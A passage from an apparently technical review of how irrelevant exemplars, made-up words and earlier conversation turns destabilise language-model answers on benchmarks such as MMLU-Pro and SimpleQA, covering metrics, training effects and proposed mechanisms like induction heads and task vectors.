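In the condition closest to irrelevant exemplars, Zhang and colleagues replaced the made-up words with a conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 20 questions drawn at random from the same benchmark before it received the target question. One MMLU-Pro conversation began with a ten-option question about the mode of eight numbers, which the model answered with a letter and a sentence of explanation. The next question was about what a line of Python code would print. If the target were a chemistry question, these two questions would resemble the genetics exemplar before the acid question, with the same task and lettered format but different subjects. Because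 the selection was random, however, some of the 20 questions could have come from the target question's own subject.

The experiment compared this history with made-up words, random real tokens and random web pages, on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. All four made GPT-5.4's answers less stable, and the earlier questions gave the highest INS on both benchmarks. Because the exact values for made-up words are in the main results, the rankings set limits on the values for the conversation, in per cent:

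| GPT-5.4 | Made-up words | 20 earlier questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| INS on MMLU-Pro | 4.6 | above 4.6, the highest of the four |
| WTD on MMLU-Pro | 26.2, the highest of the four | below 26.2 |
| INS on SimpleQA | 2.3 | above 2.3, the highest of the four |
| WTD on SimpleQA | 7.4, the lowest of the four | above 7.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, the conversation changed GPT-5.4's chances of answering correctly more than made-up words did, but it did less damage to the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The extra change must therefore have been gains, or losses spread over more questions. Some gains would be unsurprising, because 20 answered questions demonstrate the task, and exemplars from unrelated subjects raised average accuracy slightly above the zero-shot baseline in the MMLU experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues. That small rise could be the net result of answers flipping in both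 directions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversation had the largest effect because its question-and-answer format is most like the target task. Greater length probably doesn't explain the effect. GPT-5.4's answers on MMLU-Pro averaged about 140 tokens, so 20 of them total roughly 2,800, and the questions would have to be very long for the conversation to reach the 10,000 tokens of the made-up passages. But the conversation was also the only context split into separate turns and the only one containing the model's own answers, and the experiment didn't vary these features one at a time.

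Some of those earlier answers were also wrong, whereas a developer's exemplars would normally all be correct. GPT-5.4 scored 81% on MMLU-Pro and 31% on SimpleQA, so a typical conversation would have included about four earlier questions that the model didn't answer correctly on MMLU-Pro and about 14 on SimpleQA. The experiment has no matched baseline, such as 20 earlier chemistry questions before a chemistry question, so it can't show how much of the instability came from the change of subject.

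The four kinds of text affected some of the same questions. The changes they caused in GPT-5.4's answers had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Sampling noise lowers both figures, and correcting for it gives about 0.4 for each, assuming the noise was similar for all four kinds of text. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is an open model, so the experimenters could avoid sampling noise by reading the probability it gave to the correct letter. The correlation there was 0.70, but that test used a different model and contexts of only 1,000 tokens. A question whose answer changes after made-up words is therefore more likely than most to change after a genetics problem, but the overlap is too small to reliably predict which of GPT-5.4's answers will change.

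Jara--Mikolajczak, Lavergne and colleagues (2026) also found stable averages, in much longer conversations. In *Robustesse des LLM dans les contextes longs, hallucinations et détection sur questions-réponses*, they asked seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters up to 400 general-knowledge questions in a row. The share of wrong answers stayed flat, at about 18% for the largest model and 76% for the worst of the small ones. In even longer conversations, most models remained steady up to 75,000 tokens, and two of the smaller ones got worse at 100,000.

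The result changed when Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues replaced the models' own earlier answers with the correct ones from the benchmark. Error rates rose for all seven models, from 18% to 21% for Gemma-3-27B and from 50% to 61% for Qwen3-4B. They attribute the rise to differences in style, format and content between the reference answers and what the model would have written. If they are right, a developer's exemplars could do more harm than a real conversation of the same length, because someone other than the model usually writes them. These error rates are averages, so the 11-point rise for Qwen3-4B could reflect a larger number of new errors, partly offset by corrections.

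### Which questions flip

Most of the change comes from a minority of questions. When Zhang and colleagues put made-up words before MMLU-Pro questions, the 10% of questions with the largest gains and the 10% with the largest losses accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

GPT-5.5 labeled the errors in GPT-5.4's answers to questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20%. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were calculation errors. One question was to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without the made-up words, GPT-5.4 began with option A, 19, then calculated 20 and switched to the right letter. With the made-up words, it also began with A, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. On SimpleQA, almost all the new errors were factual, such as naming Napoli instead of Liverpool as the runner-up in a football group.

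Made-up words also corrected some errors. When asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but it correctly chose E when made-up words came before the question. Misreadings of this kind accounted for 21% of the errors that disappeared on MMLU-Pro and only 6% of the new errors.

The affected questions differ almost completely from one model to another. On MMLU-Pro, pairs of models shared about eight of their 50 worst-affected questions out of 500, compared with about five expected by chance. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain the lack of correlation, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable. When the experimenters split a model's answers into random halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between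 two models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

These results are evidence against the idea that some questions flip for any model because they are badly worded. Three models rated each question's ambiguity, and their ratings were unrelated to the size or direction of GPT-5.4's changes. GPT-5.4's own uncertainty was a better predictor of size, with larger changes tending to occur on questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. The correlation was 0.21 when uncertainty and change were measured on separate sets of answers, about half the highest correlation that such noisy measurements would allow. Uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy on a question would rise or fall.

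In models that accept images, *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) describes how an uncertain answer can flip. Let $m_0$ be the margin by which a model favours "yes" over "no" on its own, with a negative margin meaning "no". Irrelevant text changes the margin to approximately

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is −0.4, a "yes" margin of 0.3 becomes −0.16, which flips the answer to "no", while a margin of 2 becomes 1.2 and the answer stays "yes". As expected, flips were most common among questions with small margins.

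A uniform drop in the odds of a right answer doesn't fully explain GPT-5.4's changes. Zhang and colleagues simulated irrelevant text that lowered those odds by about 17% on every question. The simulated correlation between uncertainty and change was close to zero, well below the observed one. The made-up words must therefore have affected some questions more than others, for unknown reasons.

The length of the text also matters. Even ten tokens, or about three made-up words, caused measurable instability on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's WTD kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. For GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those after 100 tokens but only 0.08 with those after 10,000, so the longest text affected mostly different questions.

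The length of actual exemplars can also lower average accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) examined settings in which exemplars did worse than a step-by-step prompt without any. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when retrieved exemplars replaced random ones, and returned to about 68.1% when the experimenters used fewer retrieved exemplars to match the original length.

### The effect of more reasoning

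Letting a model work through a question before it answers makes it much more stable. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, so Zhang and colleagues changed its prompt to ask for step-by-step thinking. The table gives the results after made-up words, in per cent:

| Benchmark | INS, brief explanation | INS, step by step | WTD, brief explanation | WTD, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 | 1.3 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
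| GPQA | 5.6 | 2.3 | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 |

The improvement was large on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where many questions need several steps of reasoning. It was smaller on SimpleQA, perhaps because working through a question does little to help a model recall a fact.

For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, raising the reasoning effort from none to low greatly reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Accuracy without added text also rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. The low setting used only about 130 reasoning tokens per question. Going from medium to high effort didn't reduce WTD for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule when made-up words came before the question.

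The added text can also change how much a model reasons. At high effort, adding the made-up words reduced gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning tokens by 20%, from 2,041 to 1,631, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4, also at high effort, used slightly more reasoning tokens with the made-up words than without them.

### Instability during training

A model can become less stable as it becomes more accurate. Zhang and colleagues followed the open model Olmo-3-7B through its training, testing it on MMLU questions placed after 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text. INS and WTD rose gradually along with accuracy during pretraining, when the model learns to predict general text. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because when a model gives every option a probability near 25% whatever the question, the probability it gives the correct answer cannot fall far. INS and WTD jumped early in midtraining,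 a later stage with more selective data, then settled at lower values while accuracy kept improving.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, changed accuracy only modestly but made the model much less stable. The next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of responses, increased both accuracy and instability. Two other families show the same pattern between the base model and the finished one, in per cent:

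| Model | Accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, finished | 73.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B, base | 58.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B, finished | 78.5 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

These scores use the probability of the correct letter, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 counts towards INS even though the model would still choose the same option. They show rising sensitivity, but not how many answers would change. Later training also changed which questions were affected, with a correlation of only 0.01 between the changes in Gemma's base and finished versions.

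The training data may play a part. Of three models trained from the same Olmo checkpoint, the one trained on a mixture rich in question-and-answer data had an INS of 6.5% and a WTD of 20.0%, compared with 5.2% and 16.1% for the one trained on a mixture rich in mathematics and code. The model trained on the final mixture, which balanced the two, had the highest values, 6.9% and 22.1%. This evidence is only suggestive because there was one model for each mixture.

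*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It measured robustness as how consistently a model answered when the set-up changed, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across its models and datasets. Part of that link is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right can't be inconsistent often. The findings can both hold if robustness rises as a model's score on a task nears perfect, while a particular stage of training makes the model more sensitive on questions that are still hard for it.

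### Models released since July 2026

Nobody appears to have published INS or WTD for newer models, but related tests suggest that their answers can still change while their average scores stay stable. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models four labelled portraits as exemplars and asked whether other portraits were real or AI-generated. They ran the test six times with different exemplars, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the portraits. Among the July 2026 releases, the rate was 11.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 36.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemma-4-31B, an earlier model, changed its answer on 29% of the portraits, although its scores varied very little (standard deviation 0.9 points).

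All of these exemplars were relevant, and some of the changed answers were noise. GPT-5.5 changed 11.4% of its answers when given a different set of exemplars, but it also changed 9.1% when given the same prompt twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6.8% and 1.5%, so most of its changes came from the exemplars.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of 20 game tokens, and added irrelevant or unimportant sentences to the prompt, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. When the most variable fifth of the prompts was excluded, the sure payment at which GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 switched between the two options did not change, while for Claude Opus 5 it changed by up to 0.9 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are steadier because they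 more often calculate the expected value, here 10 tokens. That would fit the gains from step-by-step working on MMLU-Pro, but the study used a single choice with no right answer, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on a chemistry question.

Even without irrelevant text, the newest models are less dependable than their averages suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions in groups of four close variants, chosen because earlier models had sometimes failed them. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time, but their chance of getting all four variants right four times each averaged 85.8%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in certain questions, much as the changes after made-up words did.

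## Why unrelated exemplars influence the answer

A model may treat an unrelated exemplar as evidence about the task, copy tokens from it, carry over a compressed representation of the earlier task, or rely on the exemplar instead of its own knowledge. More than one of these can happen in the same prompt, and each would affect the answer differently when, for example, a question on hydrochloric acid follows a genetics problem.

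### Inferring the task

Most documents keep to one kind of content. A page of short biographies tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that can work out what kind of page it has will predict the next word better. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that models learn to make this inference in training and that exemplars trigger it. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the text "Marie Curie was" should continue with a nationality. They call the hidden property of the document a concept. The model's prediction is then an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

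$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The original formula uses an integral because concepts may vary continuously. As exemplars of one concept accumulate, its weight approaches 1 and the weights of the others approach 0.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on about 10 million artificial tokens. Each document followed one of five concepts, or sets of rules for which token tends to come next. The models predicted better with more exemplars and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompt followed a concept that was absent from training. In some settings, a few exemplars gave lower accuracy than none, and accuracy recovered as more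 were added. These results show that the mechanism can work in data built to suit it, but not that commercial models use it.

The mathematical proof assumes that every exemplar shares one concept with the target question, so it doesn't cover a genetics exemplar before an acid question. The formula can still show what an ideal reasoner would do. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two concepts, "general science" with a prior probability of 0.95 and "genetics" with 0.05. The pea-plant exemplar has a probability of 0.02 under general science and 0.2 under genetics. After the exemplar, the probability of genetics is

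$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.010}{0.029} \approx 34\%$$

The acid question is evidence too. If its probability is 0.02 under general science but only 0.0001 under genetics, the probability of genetics falls to

$$\frac{0.010 \times 0.0001}{0.010 \times 0.0001 + 0.019 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.000001}{0.000381} \approx 0.3\%$$

An ideal reasoner would therefore assign almost no probability to genetics by the time it answered. If option C has a probability of 0.45 under general science and 0.25 under genetics, the exemplar lowers the overall probability of C by less than 0.001. If one exemplar causes a larger drop on a clearly different question, the drop needs another explanation.

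Several exemplars from the same subject are harder to overcome. In this example, each extra genetics problem multiplies the odds of genetics by ten, while the single acid question always divides them by 200:

| Genetics exemplars | Probability of genetics after the acid question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 96% |

The last rows depend on the assumption that one concept governs the whole prompt. A reasoner that also considered "an exam that changes subject" would recover more easily. Even a firm belief that the exam is about genetics might do little damage, since genetics and chemistry exams both call for the letter of the correct option. Wrong inferences about the task should matter more when the two tasks require different actions. This is consistent with the much larger losses when commonsense exemplars preceded arithmetic problems.

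Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, explain how a few exemplars could bring up the wrong task even when they belong to the right one. In their mathematical model, every task is a linear function that turns an input $x$ into an output, and the tasks seen in training form groups. The prediction combines the groups:

$$\hat{y} = x \cdot \sum_{m} \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m$$

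Here $\tilde{\pi}_m$ is the weight of group *m* and $\tilde{w}_m$ is that group's typical function, both adjusted to fit the exemplars. With few exemplars, the weights change most, so the model retrieves a familiar task, while with many, the functions change too and the model learns the new task. In one simulation, retrieval dominated up to 32 exemplars. If the inputs look like those of the wrong group, that group's weight rises first, and the error grows before it shrinks. Lin and Lee offer this as a reason why GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one exemplar than with none.

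They also give an example in which GPT-3.5's prompt contained "What is the color of apple?", its Korean translation, and then "What is the color of banana?" The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, instead of translating the second question. The exemplar was correct and relevant, but its wording suggested a more familiar task.

A test with GPT-4 shows both stages. The exemplars followed an altered rule for addition, and Lin and Lee scored the answers against ordinary addition and against the altered rule. The table gives error rates in per cent:

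| Exemplars | Error by ordinary addition | Error by the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 49.3 | 60.5 |
| 16 | 85.1 | 16.8 |

GPT-4 mostly used ordinary addition when given two exemplars that contradicted it, but learned the altered addition rule from 16. By analogy, a model given a single pea-plant problem would most likely retrieve a familiar task, such as answering a multiple-choice science question. The acid question calls for the same task, so retrieving it could just as well help the model.

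Real models are at best approximate Bayesian reasoners. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner updates on a data point sampled from its own predictions, its prediction must stay the same on average. The order of exemplars also affects accuracy more than a strict version of the theory would suggest. Even in the artificial data, reordering the same four exemplars changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

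It is also unclear whether a model identifies a whole concept before it answers. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested four models with 24 to 72 billion weights, giving them 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to determine a hidden rule about which attributes had to be low, medium or high. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically by including attributes that had no effect. A model may use a rule it can't state, so this doesn't refute the Bayesian account. But if a model tends to treat incidental features as part of the rule, an irrelevant exemplar could mislead it. For instance, it might take the fractions in the genetics options as a sign that answers should be fractions.

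### Copying from the context

A simpler possibility is that the exemplar makes its own tokens more likely, whatever they mean. Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that complete repeated patterns. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely:

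$$[A][B] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

This works even for arbitrary sequences that did not appear in the model's training data. In the genetics-then-chemistry prompt, "Answer:" comes before the letter B in the exemplar and appears again after the acid question, so an induction head would favour B, which is the wrong answer. The paper also argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, so a mechanism that helps a model learn from relevant exemplars might also make it copy from irrelevant ones.

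In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a token a higher probability if it has appeared in the context, even without a repeated pattern. They call this contextual entrainment. They placed a short context before a factual query and measured how it changed the probability of a token from that context. Before a question about the colour of mangoes, for example, the context could be a sentence about bananas, a sentence about Canada's capital, or just the word "Promotion". Tokens from the context became more likely in all five models they tested (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models), even when the context was a single random word.

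Context raised the probability of a distracting token by a factor of 10 to 100, but that probability typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the absolute increase was often small. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 rarely changes the answer if the correct token has most of the probability. Irrelevant and random contexts also slightly lowered the score of the correct token in every model except Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only one of the five with instruction training.

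Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They searched for a small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal would widen the gap between the correct token and the distracting one, and tested the result on facts held back from the search. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. The table shows the distracting token's average position when all tokens are ranked by probability:

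| | No context | Distracting context |
|---|---|---|
| All heads active | 1,757 | 38 |
| 36 heads switched off | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed most of the effect and lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling and translation exemplars by at most about 3%. This is good causal evidence that these heads contribute to entrainment on capital cities. But different kinds of facts involved different sets of heads, each between 3% and 11% of the total, so no single circuit accounts for distraction. The correct capital also ranked first on average in all four conditions, so entrainment was strong in this test without changing the model's top choice.

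Whether such a shift changes an answer depends on how close the options were. Models first give each token a score called a logit, and adding *d* to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by $e^d$. In the earlier example, the acid question on its own gave C a probability of 0.45 and B 0.30. B overtakes C if its logit rises by more than

$$\log \frac{0.45}{0.30} \approx 0.41$$

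If C had 0.90 and B 0.03, the rise would have to exceed 3.4.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with model size in Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with 111 million to 13 billion weights. The effect followed a power law, $E(N) = aN^b$, where *N* is the number of weights. The table gives the average rise in the logit of the distracting token for three kinds of context, with examples for a question about the capital of Germany:

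| Context | Example | Smallest model | Largest model | Exponent *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related fact | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.13 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

Larger models were less affected by false and related statements but copied random words more. True but unrelated sentences, such as "The water is warm", also had a stronger effect in larger models. The exponent was +0.09, which implies an effect about 1.5 times as strong in the largest model as in the smallest. The Pythia models showed the same pattern.

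Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at both matching patterns and filtering out claims that conflict with their knowledge, but that meaningless context gives them nothing to filter. They describe the irrelevant sentences as lacking propositional content, but "The water is warm" does make a claim. These sentences differ from the others in being unrelated to the question. A genetics problem before an acid question is most like this group, so the result suggests that size alone won't stop the copying. However, neither model family has instruction training or more than 13 billion parameters, so we can only guess whether the trend extends to current models.

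Models copy most when the context contains an answer to the target question itself. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in the prompt, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 39% on average after a user's wrong suggestion and by 37% after wrong earlier replies.

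They also tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion weights on GPQA Diamond, using a randomly chosen wrong option as the planted answer. Each question has three wrong options, so if the models had ignored the planted answer, about a third of their wrong answers would have matched it by chance. The share was 45% to 87% after two repetitions and 75% to 99% after ten. The models also became more certain, and their accuracy on a question without the planted answer was only weakly related to their accuracy with it. Such strong copying can therefore override answers that a model otherwise gives reliably.

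Correct material had a similar influence. On one programming problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts. When the conversation contained a correct solution repeated over five turns, it wrote the same program all 50 times.

These results set an upper limit on copying but provide little information about the typical loss from irrelevant exemplars. A cooperative reader might reasonably treat a wrong answer to the target question as evidence, especially after several repetitions, but would have no such reason to consider the B after the pea-plant problem. In the experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues, five exemplars that shared a letter barely lowered accuracy, so models seem to copy letters from other questions only weakly. Letters are also a poor target for contextual entrainment, because all four already appear among the acid question's options. The exemplar's "1/4"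 would stand out more in a prompt that calls for a number.

Copying can't explain everything either. Made-up words changed recent models' answers even though they contained no answers to copy, and making "qzdk" more likely doesn't account for a mistake in arithmetic. The extra text must also disturb the processing of the question in another way, for example by drawing attention away from relevant tokens, but the experiment with made-up words did not examine the models' internal processing.

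### Carrying over a compressed task

A model may also compress what the exemplars have in common into a pattern of internal numbers and apply it to the next question, which is a mechanism between inferring an abstract concept and copying a token. Researchers call this pattern a task vector or function vector. For pairs such as "cat, cats" and "dog, dogs", it would represent something like "give the plural", without storing the particular words.

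*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) located the attention heads that contribute most to these patterns by measuring how each head's output affected the answer. Across many tasks, the most influential heads attended mainly to the exemplars' answers. Some were also induction heads, but others did not show the copying typical of induction heads when tested on random repeated tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise found that function-vector heads and induction heads are distinct but correlated. According to the summary in *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 paper's main result is that learning from a few exemplars in larger models depends primarily on the function-vector heads, while induction heads may be a precursor during training.

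If the pattern comes mostly from the exemplars' answers, the answer format should matter more than the subject. The pea-plant exemplar might produce something like "give the letter of the right option", which also suits the acid question. An exemplar that ends in a summary or a grammatical tag would produce the wrong pattern for that question. This agrees with Chatterjee and colleagues' finding that exemplars with lettered options helped on lettered questions and exemplars in other formats hurt. The support is indirect because they measured accuracy and did not extract vectors.

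Rød and colleagues studied how quickly a model abandons an earlier task. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on pairs of inputs and outputs from either a linear or a quadratic function of two numbers:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \qquad\qquad y = \frac{w_1x_1^2 + w_2x_2^2}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ were new for each sequence, so the model had to work them out from the exemplars. Each test sequence had up to 20 linear exemplars, then up to 20 quadratic ones, then a quadratic question. Errors grew with more linear exemplars and shrank with more quadratic ones, though each additional quadratic exemplar helped less. Without linear exemplars, more than two quadratic ones usually brought the error close to zero.

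Training order also mattered. Models that trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic questions, but partly forgot how to handle linear ones. Models that saw both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least. When there were very few quadratic exemplars, adding a small number of irrelevant linear ones sometimes reduced the error.

The genetics-then-chemistry prompt should be easier than the small models' test for two reasons. None of the small models' training sequences switched from one kind of function to the other, whereas ordinary text often changes topic. A real acid question also indicates its topic, while the question in their test was just a pair of random numbers, which gave no hint of the rule. In the Bayesian example, an equally uninformative acid question would be as probable under one concept as the other, so the probability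 of genetics would stay at 34%. Rød and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large commercial models.

They also mention an experiment in which the language model Vicuna-13B answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, but only about 75% correctly when one prompt contained eight stories. The experimenters had chosen stories on which the model made no mistakes, so changing the prompt could not raise the score. The stories may also have been easier to confuse with each other than a pea plant and an acid.

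### Displacing knowledge

Exemplars may also make a model less likely to use its existing knowledge. Jang and colleagues explain this way why ten exemplars with the right formula changed GPT-5.2's accuracy on calculation problems. They had GPT-4o classify each written solution as deriving the answer from a scientific law, estimating it from numbers, or mixing the two, to measure the shift from deriving answers to fitting patterns in the exemplars' numbers. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators on 96 of 100 solutions.

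| Field | Derived from a law, no exemplars | Derived from a law, ten exemplars | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 100.0% | 80.3% | −15.7 points |
| Chemistry | 91.8% | 81.3% | −6.2 |
| Physics | 99.8% | 93.8% | +0.2 |
| Biology | 87.8% | 74.7% | +1.3 |
| Geoscience | 85.7% | 65.7% | +13.3 |

Pure or partial fitting became more common in every field, but that explains only part of the change in accuracy. In economics, solutions that still derived the answer from a law were right 78.2% of the time, down from 88.3%. If their accuracy had stayed at 88.3%, overall accuracy would have fallen by about 7.5 points instead of 15.7. So roughly half of the loss came from lower accuracy among solutions that still used a law, assuming that the exemplars did not change which problems fell into that group.

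The gain in geoscience also has a simpler explanation than fitting. GPT-5.2 often knew the right law but misread how the question defined a change. In one problem, it subtracted an increase in depth instead of adding it. The exemplars showed the intended meaning, and accuracy on that problem rose from 26% to 100%. Across geoscience, the accuracy of solutions derived from a law rose from 54.1% to 71.6%. Jang and colleagues call the overall gain apparent, but some of it seems to be a real gain from clarifying ambiguous questions.

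The chemistry result is the least secure. It combines 12 kinds of problem with very different outcomes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44% on problems about battery cell voltage and rose from 12% to 78% on problems about electrode reactions. When Jang and colleagues allowed for this variation, the estimated loss was 5.3 points and no longer statistically significant. With the same exemplars, chemistry accuracy fell by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.2 for DeepSeek V3, but rose by 5.3 for Llama 4 Maverick. The loss in economics and the gain in geoscience appeared in all four models.

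Jang and colleagues measured answer probabilities in three smaller open models, which avoids the need to classify written solutions. For each problem, they fitted a straight-line formula to the ten exemplars and compared the probability of its prediction with that of the correct answer. The exemplars raised the log-probability of the fitted answer by 1.4 to 2.8 and lowered that of the correct answer by 0.9 to 1.7. A fall of 1.7 means the correct answer became less than a fifth as likely. The exemplars therefore suppressed the correct answer as well as adding a competing one, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

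Another test replaced the scientific vocabulary with invented terms but kept the mathematics. GPT-5.2's chemistry accuracy without exemplars fell from 66.0% to 13.8%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model recalls laws by recognising words, which makes the knowledge easy to displace. But the words also carry information, and a person who didn't know that the numbers described a gas would have no reason to apply the gas law either. The acid question still contains "hydrochloric acid" and "pH" after a genetics exemplar, so the cue to recall the right chemistry remains.

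The exemplars in this study match the target question in subject, so they are a useful control. A loss after biology exemplars counts as interference from biology only if it is larger than the loss after chemistry exemplars.

Jang and colleagues also tried exemplars that were less relevant. These showed full working for other problems in the same field, so the target question needed a different formula. Before a question about the pH of a solution, for instance, an exemplar might solve for the pressure of a gas. The table compares accuracy in per cent:

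| Field | No exemplars | Ten with the same formula, no working | Ten with other formulas, full working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 62.2 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

Economics still lost 10.8 points. The 3.8-point difference in chemistry could be noise, since the last column has only 360 answers per field. Jang and colleagues take the results as evidence that displacement persists when exemplars include reasoning. But fitting numbers can't easily explain the results, because a model can't interpolate between the answers to ten problems that ask for different quantities. The model may have imitated an unsuitable procedure instead, but the paper doesn't break down the solutions to show whether it did.

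The smaller loss in economics fits the idea that exemplars do less harm when a model can't reuse their numbers. But this test changed the formula and added the working at the same time, so it can't show which change reduced the loss.

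## Whether reasoning models and better prompts prevent the harm

Long reasoning seems to reduce the harm from irrelevant exemplars without removing it. A reasoning model can identify a genetics exemplar as irrelevant to a question about acids, but the exemplar stays in the prompt and can influence every step of the reasoning. The easiest remedy is to leave the exemplars out, which is hard to improve on if the model can answer in the right format without them.

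### What developers advise

The best-known warning about exemplars and reasoning models comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on an early open reasoning model. The developers wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. They gave no supporting scores and did not say what exemplars they had tried. Newer models have long since replaced R1, so the remark is now mainly of historical interest.

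Current advice is less uniform. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers models such as o3 and o4-mini, recommends starting without exemplars and adding some only if needed, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a newer guide that recommends GPT-5.5 as the default, says only that reasoning models and other models might need different prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is more favourable to exemplars, mainly as a way to control format, tone and structure. It recommends exemplars that closely match the actual use, with tags around each one to separate it from the instructions. Another version of Anthropic's guide suggests three to five exemplars. None of this guidance supports putting a genetics exemplar before a chemistry question, though it is advice rather than measurement.

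### Similar exemplars that mislead reasoning models

One possible explanation for DeepSeek's remark is that people wrote the usual exemplars for weaker models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* by using DeepSeek-R1's detailed solutions as exemplars. They searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the ones most similar to each target question. The targets came from GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on R1's solutions.

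Every model did worse with exemplars than without them on both benchmarks. On AIME, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one exemplar lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%, and three lowered it by 4% to 8%.

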